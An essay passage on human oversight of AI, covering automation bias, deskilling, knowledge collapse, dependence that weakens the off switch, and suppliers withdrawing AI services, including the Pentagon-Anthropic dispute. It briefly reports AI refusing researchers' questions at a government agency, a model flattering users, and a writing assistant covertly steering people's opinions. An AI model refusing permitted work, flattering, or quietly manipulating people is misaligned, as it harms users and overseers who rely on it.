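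The Lima statement doesn't define control or provide any way to check it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why checking would be difficult. Under a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has a comparable measurement for what a piece of software will do.

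A president could also keep the decision while AI prepared everything leading up to it. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect the armed forces' command systems, including nuclear command, with AI sorting and interpreting the incoming information. In 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the computer showed so few missiles. A leader with ten minutes and a confident AI summary may have no such grounds for doubt, even if the law leaves the decision to them.

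### Green's case against required oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software governments use. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some emphasize officials' power to overrule the software, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful." Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

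The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations of the software's reasoning don't reliably help. Later evidence largely supports him. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI.

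Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes bad systems easier to defend. Officials can answer complaints about an unreliable tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, and the frontline worker then takes the blame when the tool fails. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though the company kept its formula secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges to use discretion. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and think they no longer have to worry about the AI.

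Green would replace this with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. If reviewers couldn't catch the algorithm's errors, the agency couldn't use their presence as a defense.

Green seems right about where the burden of proof should lie, but the evidence against human reviewers is less complete than his conclusion suggests. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose software sometimes showed wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The workers were more likely to overrule the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could see the family's records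 and hear the caller, while participants in most experiments see only the information the software uses.

Green's rule could also keep out useful tools if agencies test only the algorithm and not the officials who make the decisions now. Judges in New York never had to prove that their bail decisions were good. An agency that rejects an algorithm with a 10% error rate and keeps officials with a 20% error rate doesn't protect anyone, so a fair review would test both the same way.

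### What makes review better

The AI Act relies partly on people knowing about automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this approach is hard to enforce and neglects bad design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Knowledge alone doesn't seem to offer much protection. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice on six cases to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice.

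Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer has a clearer effect, though not always a good one. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. A 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues gave doctors an AI system that compared its diagnosis with theirs and pointed out the differences. Doctors scored 82% when they went first, 85% when the AI did, and 75% with ordinary reference sources.

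A calculation with invented numbers shows when going first pays. Suppose reviewers who see the AI's answer first keep 97% of its correct answers and reject 20% of its wrong ones. Reviewers who decide first keep 90% and reject 50%. For yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, 100 cases turn out like this:

| AI's correct answers | Right after review, AI first | Right after review, human first |
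|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66 | 74 |
| 80 | about 82 | 82 |
| 95 | 93 | 88 |

Asking people to decide before they see the system's answer helps when the system is mediocre. It hurts when the system is excellent, unless the errors people catch this way are much worse than the ones they introduce, as is often the case for decisions reserved for humans. An organization with a very accurate system could ask people to decide first on a random sample of cases, which would also show how often people and the system disagree.

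Other kinds of friction work in a similar way. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos studied 199 people using AI suggestions to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to wait for the suggestion, request it or decide before seeing it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were just given a suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the poorest ratings to the designs that helped most. A company competing for users has little reason to add such friction, so it will probably appear only where an employer or a law requires it.

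Reviewers need time to find an AI's mistakes. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that giving people more time helped them move away from an AI's wrong prediction, and suggested saving the extra time for cases where the AI is unsure. Workplaces often give reviewers very little time. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, which would have required more than 70 doctors working full time over those two months. An agency that says a person will review every decision should be able to show that it has hired enough people to do it.

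Researchers have done few experiments on the authority to reject a system's recommendation, so the best evidence comes from workplaces. From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks had the right to change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons people gave included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Clerks in that position have control on paper but not in practice. The AI Act will partly address this by requiring organizations that use high-risk systems to give overseers authority and support as well as training. An employer could go further by not making staff justify rejecting a recommendation more thoroughly than accepting it.

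### Using AI to strengthen human judgment

AI can also inform a decision without recommending one. In a criminal case, a system could list comparable cases, forecast the risk of reoffending under each possible prison sentence, and write the best arguments for a lighter sentence and for a harsher one. The judge would then decide and give reasons. Supporters hope that people will think better with AI than they did before it existed, as well as keep the formal power to decide.

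Some evidence supports each part of the idea. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast real events in 2024 and found that those with an advanced AI assistant were about a quarter more accurate. An assistant designed to give overconfident advice also helped, so people may have gained from the extra information or from talking the question through, regardless of how good the assistant's forecasts were.

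Akbir Khan and colleagues tested opposing arguments by having two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Unlike in most arguments about how to punish someone, every question had a right answer, and the models could support their case with quotations that the software had verified.

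AI may also help groups find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that read people's opinions on British political questions and drafted statements the group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. Before voting on a constitutional amendment, a parliament could use a similar system to find wording that more members could accept.

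The same tools can steer people. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that quietly favored one side, which shifted what they wrote and what they said they believed afterward. A list of options can also steer a decision, because people may not consider options it leaves out. Using systems from two suppliers to prepare the opposing cases would reduce the risk, although models trained on similar data may miss the same things. Forecasts are easier to check because an agency can record them and later compare them with what happened.

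### What developers tell their models about reliance

Some of the guidelines AI companies publish for their models deal with reliance. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should simply help. If the person has said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that while caring whether they also have people to turn to.

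Since October 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has included a section on respecting people's ties to the real world. It discourages replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI also said in August 2025 that when someone asks whether to break up with a partner, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the decision instead of giving an answer.

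Reflective endorsement is a good standard for one person's reliance, because it allows people to rely on AI for skills they would rather not learn, such as coding. It is hard to apply, since the model has to guess what the person would think on reflection, often from a few lines of text. Users' ratings are a poor guide, since people tend to rate a conversation highly even when it has left them with false beliefs. The companies also write these guidelines, can change them, and earn more when people use their products more.

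The standard would have done little to help the farming cooperative that came to depend on its free advisory service. Every member could have reflected carefully and still endorsed asking the service about a diseased leaf. Those questions would not have prompted the service to mention that the cooperative wasn't replacing field advisers who left.

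## Losing the ability to manage without AI

The farming cooperative lost its ability to manage without the free advisory service in three ways at once. Experienced growers stopped inspecting leaves and got worse at recognizing disease. Their children had the service on their phones when they started farming, so they never learned to recognize disease themselves. And even the most skilled farmers had never been able to grow the new seed varieties without the service.

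*Deskilling* is the loss of a human skill because a machine now does the work. Strictly, the term applies only to the experienced growers, who could probably recover their skill with practice. Their children, who never had the skill, would need teachers, and the only people who could teach them are getting older and more out of practice. Even trained farmers could not manage the new seed by eye, so to farm without AI they would have to go back to the old seed, if anyone still sells it.

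### Skills that fade

The most direct evidence that AI makes people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge them partly by how often they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers in the three months before and after they introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious spots. The centers then used it for only some patients. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, according to figures reported by HMP Global Learning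 Network, a medical publisher.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop in detection. The centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may miss more. Randomized trials have generally found that AI raises detection, from 40% to 55% in one trial covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. Yet even with AI, the doctors at these centers found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before AI was introduced, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

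A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters wide.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
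|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the results were adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other patients at the time, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. It may also matter that AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they had little reason to rely on it.

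The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. The last phase came about 17 months after the first, and one might expect doctors early in their careers to improve in that time. With no comparison group, the trial can't show whether AI reduced that improvement. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, and the best of them improved faster, but three years of practice alone might explain that.

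Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are. People who once had a skill can likely regain it, so the bigger danger is probably to those who never acquire it.

### Skills that people never learn

In a 2025 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI in mathematics lessons with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practiced with only books and notes, a second also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided revealing the answer. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On a later test without AI, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as that group.

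The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but its users learned no more than students without AI, even though they did far better during practice. The tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions. The ordinary chatbot got the problems right only about half the time, so some of its users may have suffered from bad teaching as well as from too little effort. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it might also be easier to copy from.

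Adults learning on the job can have the same trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterward, which they took without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

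The gap between programmers with and without the AI assistant was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most to check what AI writes. Programmers without the assistant typically ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, while those with it typically ran into one.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the seven may have been keener to learn. Participants also had no need for Trio after the experiment, and a one-hour experiment can't show what happens over a year in a job. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with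 agents that do the whole task, since their users don't even have to write questions.

AI has also raised people's unaided skill. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support, workers still did better during outages of their AI assistant than they had before it arrived, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves made from 1950 to 2021 by professional players of the board game Go and found that players' decisions improved markedly after AI surpassed the best humans, although players can't consult AI during a match. In both cases, people saw good examples and then repeatedly had to act on their own, practice that a programmer misses by pasting in a finished answer.

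### Tasks that people could never do

Some people depend on AI without having lost any skill. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Emma Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data science with AI's help. The consultants couldn't do the same work without it afterwards, and Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an "exoskeleton." A consulting firm that sells such work to clients depends on AI from the first contract, even though its staff are as skilled as before.

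In other cases people could still do the work without AI but no longer want to. In August 2025, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, began an experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. The programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. METR had trouble recruiting programmers willing to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

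METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have kept some people away. But in Shen and Tamkin's early trials, which had strict rules and a flat fee, 35% of people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings.

The 18 extra hours are the time programmers would lose by giving up AI. That figure rose because AI improved, not because programmers became less skilled. People can also overestimate this loss. In METR's first study, in early 2025, programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them faster. METR now thinks AI probably does speed them up, but it can't tell by how much because its data leave out the users keenest on AI and the tasks they most wanted it for.

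### How good advice could shrink shared knowledge

Each farmer's choice to rely on AI also affects what the neighbors know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could harm a whole community. In the model, good decisions require both *general* knowledge, such as how a plant disease spreads, and *context-specific* knowledge, such as how one field drains.

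A farmer who works out what is wrong with her field also learns a little about the disease in general, which she passes on to her neighbors. Her reward is a healthy crop, and nobody pays her for what the neighbors learn. If an AI system can diagnose her field almost as well as she can, she sensibly studies less, and her crop does better than before. But the neighbors learn less from her, and the next generation starts with less general knowledge. Information about a field is worth less to someone who doesn't understand the disease, so they have even less reason to study.

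General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases appear, so a community has to keep learning just to stand still. If *K* is its general knowledge, *L* is what people newly learn and share, and *d* is how fast the world changes, then

1 / next year's *K* = 1 / (*K* + *L*) + *d*

With *d* at 0.1 and *K* at 5, people must contribute 5 a year to keep *K* constant. If AI leads them to contribute only 2, *K* falls to about 4.1 after a year and would eventually settle near 3.6 if contributions stayed there. But *K* may fall further, because people have less reason to learn when they know less.

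Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. When *K* is already small, a community with half as much knowledge needs only a quarter as much learning to maintain it. Halving *K* also cuts the reward for learning by about 29%. The table compares the effort people would still make with the quarter needed.

| Cut in effort when the reward falls 1% | Effort left when knowledge halves | Result |
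|---|---|---|
| 2% | One half | Knowledge recovers |
| 4% | One quarter | Borderline |
| 6% | One eighth | Knowledge keeps shrinking |

Above 4%, a community that starts with little knowledge loses it all. One that starts with plenty can keep most of it if AI's advice is only moderately accurate, but past a certain level of accuracy, every community loses all its knowledge. Below 4%, no community loses everything, though more accurate advice still leaves communities with less general knowledge.

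*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this response. Four percent looks high, because most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are below 1%, although people may give up studying more readily than paid work. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive. This suggests that hobbies and unlicensed trades are more at risk than medicine.

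The result that nearly perfect advice eventually does harm even below 4% depends on a different assumption. In the basic model, only people produce general knowledge, and advice about a particular case is worthless without it. But people are no longer the only source of general knowledge in mathematics, where AI finds new results and computers can check the proofs. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add general knowledge, the community's knowledge no longer falls to zero. That helps the farmers' harvests, but they would then rely on AI for general knowledge as well as for advice.

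The model also leaves out teaching between generations. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each cohort lives through one period with no elders, and argues that including elders would change the results on stability. Elders could slow a collapse, but only if the young still ask them questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which firms automate the junior jobs where novices learn from experts, so the experts' knowledge is lost when they retire.

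Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The decline was not limited to duplicates or beginners' questions. This is evidence that people share less, but it doesn't show that they know less, because programmers who stopped posting may have learned the same things from a chatbot.

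One remedy in the model is to make AI's advice deliberately less accurate. If knowledge has already fallen too far, a temporary ban would come first. Doctors would have to give today's patients worse advice for the sake of future ones, and few governments would dare to propose that. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help. The cooperative could pay some members to run field trials and publish the results, which would cost little and wouldn't make anyone's advice worse.

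### When the off switch still works

An organization can lose a skill even if no single employee does. Suppose a hospital has ten people who can do a job by hand, needs six of them to treat its patients without AI, and loses two a year to retirement and other jobs. If new staff learn only the AI system, the hospital will have just six such people after two years and too few during the third. Training two people a year to do the job by hand would keep it at ten.

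The hospital may also need more people over time to cover the work by hand, because AI lets staff treat more patients and the hospital expands to match. The last column of the table shows the case where this number rises by one each year.

| End of year | Able to work by hand, no training | Able to work by hand, two trained a year | Needed if the hospital expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
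| 1 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

An expanding hospital that trains nobody falls short in its second year. One that trains two people a year still falls short in its fifth, although it has lost no skill.

Now suppose the hospital didn't expand or train anyone, and after three years the AI system starts to mishandle one patient in 50. The off switch works, but the four people left can treat only two thirds of the patients, so switching the system off would leave a third without care. A responsible director would probably leave it on for now, knowing that it harms people. The hospital still has formal control of the system but has lost effective control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes human dependence among the reasons why an off switch may not be enough.

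The director could start training people at that point, but would have to train more than two a year to raise the number of experts. With three a year, the hospital would have six experts again at the end of the fifth year. This assumes that people can learn the job within a year and that the four remaining experts have time to teach. If the job is reading scans, training takes many years.

Other changes also make it harder to stop using AI. The hospital throws out its paper forms, the makers of older equipment close, and insurers start to demand reports that only the AI system can produce. Each change saves money, but no one's accounts show the lost ability to stop. A hospital that adopted AI because it could easily go back should therefore check every year whether it still can.

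### Didn't people say this about calculators?

People have worried about lost skills at least since Plato, who had Socrates complain that writing would weaken memory. Many people can no longer read a paper map well or do long division, and few are worse off. In a 2003 analysis of 54 studies, Aimee Ellington found that using calculators didn't hinder students' mathematical skills, even on tests that didn't allow calculators. Keeping every old skill would also take a lot of time that people could spend learning something more useful.

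Calculators are unusually safe to depend on. Nearly everyone has one, they rarely make mistakes, and if one breaks, another gives the same answer. The user still decides what to calculate, and someone who needs long division can relearn it in an afternoon. An AI service that advises on cancer treatment has few of these advantages. It can be wrong without anyone noticing, many hospitals may use the same one, and a person needs years of training to check its advice.

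Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found in 2020 that people who used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory. In the very small group of 13 people they tested again three years later, the heaviest users had declined most. The loss seems tolerable for most drivers, but it is more serious for warships, because an enemy could jam the signal. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and started teaching it again in 2015.

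The navy's experience mostly supports the people who aren't worried. It went without the training for well over a decade, then restored it without much trouble. But it could do so because navigation by the stars hadn't changed, the books still existed, and enough people remembered how to teach it. A society can safely let most skills go if it keeps a few experts and good records. It should be more careful with skills that take years to learn and that people need in order to notice when AI is wrong.

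### Drills, training and fallback plans

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots fly airliners most of the time. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of a plane they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

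Pilots who rely on automation seem to lose their thinking skills before their manual ones. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. Their hands-on flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. They seemed to retain these skills better if they had paid attention while the automation was flying. Hospital drills should therefore have staff diagnose and decide without AI, as well as carry out procedures by hand.

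Drills can also become too familiar. In another simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that 18 pilots handled emergencies well when these happened as they had in training, but much less reliably when they came as a surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues later trained 20 pilots and found that those who had practiced with unpredictable variations coped better with a new problem. An annual test on a known date would probably make staff look readier than they are.

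Some skills also need practice more than once a year. In a 2019 trial, Robert Anderson and colleagues had 167 hospital workers practice CPR at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practiced every month performed it excellently, compared with 15% of those who practiced once a year. CPR is a physical skill, and diagnostic skill may fade more slowly. Hospitals can find out by measuring how well their doctors work without AI, as Sánchez recommends.

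Practising without AI needn't endanger patients. A doctor can examine a tenth of patients unaided while the AI system runs in the background, then check anything the system found that the doctor missed. The patients still benefit from AI, and the hospital gets a regular measure of unaided skill. That measure would have shown a loss like the one in Poland within months.

Practice does little for people who never learned a skill, so they need protected training. Matt Beane studied surgical trainees in American teaching hospitals and found that robots had reduced their chances to operate. In traditional surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant, but a surgeon with a robot can do nearly everything alone while the trainee watches. Most trainees got too little practice to become good at robotic surgery. This happened without anyone deciding to stop teaching them, so a hospital that wants new experts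 has to reserve cases for trainees, even when that takes longer. Pedersen and colleagues recommend using AI mainly for less experienced doctors, since they benefited most from it. That is reasonable for today's patients, as long as those doctors also do enough work without AI.

A fallback plan sets out what to do when AI stops working and people can't fully replace it. The hospital that needs six people for a full service might need only three for emergencies, and could postpone everything else. The cooperative could store enough of the old seed for one season. Such plans often work less well than expected. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied American hospitals after criminals locked their computers and demanded a ransom. The hospitals treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week, and the death rate among patients who were already there rose by more than a third.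 American hospitals normally have to run two emergency exercises a year. They largely choose the emergency themselves, so one of the exercises could be a day without AI.

Keeping people able to work without AI costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. A hospital that trains two extra people a year may also lose them to a competitor that trains nobody, so it has good reason to leave the training to others. Regulators can remove that incentive by setting the same requirement for everyone. In the United States, for example, however good the autopilot is, airline pilots may not carry passengers unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days.

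## Suppliers who can withdraw the service, and how countries protect themselves

A supplier that gives a farming cooperative free AI advice can start charging for it, change the model behind it, forbid some uses or shut the service down. It may never need to do any of these things to influence the cooperative's members. If they know that next season's crop depends on the service, they will hesitate to complain publicly about the pesticide it recommends, even if nobody has threatened them.

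In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman traced this kind of power to the ability to interrupt trade, which is greatest when one side would lose far more than the other. Suppose the cooperative would lose 100 from a cut-off and the supplier would lose 2. The members would then accept almost any demand that left them less than 100 worse off. If a rival could take over within a week and the members would lose only 10, they would leave rather than accept anything worse than that. The supplier's threat would then be worth a tenth as much, even though it could switch off the service just as easily.

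Suppliers have reasons not to withdraw a service. For example, other customers may start looking for alternatives when they see one lose access. But the supplier doesn't always get to decide, because its government or its own suppliers can force it to cut a customer off.

### Services that people lost

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many people had built routines around GPT-4o, and some said losing it was like losing a friend. Paying subscribers threatened to cancel, and within days OpenAI gave them the old model back. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, with about two weeks' notice, and ignored the petitions to keep it. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people, but too few to cost the company much by leaving. Some of them may be better off,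 since GPT-4o tended to flatter people, and preventing suppliers from withdrawing models would also keep harmful ones in use.

Companies that build on someone else's model can lose access to it for commercial reasons. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude. In the meantime, most of Windsurf's customers could keep working by using other models.

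A government can cut off users who have no dispute with their supplier. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using that model and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass a safeguard against finding software vulnerabilities. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, a legal analysis. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but objected that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a product used by so many people. By November the public could use a successor, Fable 5.2. Customers still had Anthropic's older models during the cut-off, but a foreign company that needed the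 newest one couldn't have kept access by negotiating with Anthropic, because the US government had made the decision.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also put pressure on a supplier when they are large customers. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon would not let a vendor decide how it used a tool it had bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

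In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the department ordered it removed within 180 days, according to the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

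Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February, so even the full $200 million was less than 2% of that. The designation was a much bigger threat because it required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, and many large American companies do some work for the military.

Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin, in California, found it contradictory to treat the company as both essential and dangerous. This is good evidence about the government's motives, but the two views are consistent when a customer is dependent, because the supplier it needs most is also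 the one whose refusal would hurt it most.

Two courts have ruled on the dispute. On August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the company had no backdoor into models deployed in national security systems. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one under a different law, which it read as not requiring a bad motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear a refusal during active operations because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms.

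The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Contractors that built Claude into their military work have to plan for losing access to it, even though they had no part in the dispute.

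The appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any closed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it, as most AI companies can. An army has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order during a battle, but one of the two limits would have protected Americans from surveillance by their own government. It would be better for Congress to write such limits than for a company to, but until Congress does, a supplier that can refuse provides some protection.

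### South Korea's "AI for All"

South Korea is trying to reduce its exposure to foreign AI suppliers. On December 15, 2026, it will launch "AI for All," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s ‘AI for all’ launches Dec. 15*. The program will offer free AI services with no usage limits to all of the country's roughly 52 million people. About 23 million Koreans use generative AI, mostly from foreign companies, and only about 2 million of them pay. Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, report that the government wants to protect the other 21 million in case foreign suppliers raise fees or restrict use.

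The state pays part of the cost, but private companies run the service. In August the science ministry chose three consortia from six applicants, each with its own models and partners. The Korea Times' *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (2026) and the companies' later plans give the main differences:

| Lead company | Main models | What it emphasizes |
|---|---|---|
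| **SK Telecom** | Its own A.X K2 | An agent that makes phone calls for people |
| **KT** | Its own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | Finding and using public services |
| **Kakao** | Its own Kanana and LG's EXAONE models | Finance and tasks inside its messaging app |

Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform, did not take part, reportedly because of the tight schedule and the requirement to use other companies' models.

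That duty is part of the rules on Korean content. At least half of the service must run on Korean models that meet the state's standard for independent development, and at least 30% on models from Korean companies other than the operator, according to 서울신문's *정부, 전국민 사용할 ‘모두의 AI’ 만든다…연내 출시 목표* (2026). PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* (2026) adds the two shares to get the government's target of 80%. Operators may use foreign models for a few necessary functions, but they can't spend public money on them. SK Telecom plans to go further by ending the foreign-model chatbot in its existing app, which has more than 10 million monthly users, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026). Some people will lose a foreign service because of a program designed to protect them from such losses, though they will still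 be able to get foreign-model chatbots elsewhere.

This year the government is lending the consortia 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* (Han and Shin, 2026) reports a 2027 budget of 250 billion won, or roughly $170 million. About 170 billion will lease some 2,000 chips, 30 billion will go directly to the consortia, and 50 billion will help connect agents that other developers build. If each consortium reaches its target of 5 million monthly users, the budget comes to about 17,000 won per user for the year, less than one month of a $20 subscription. The companies also have to contribute their own money.

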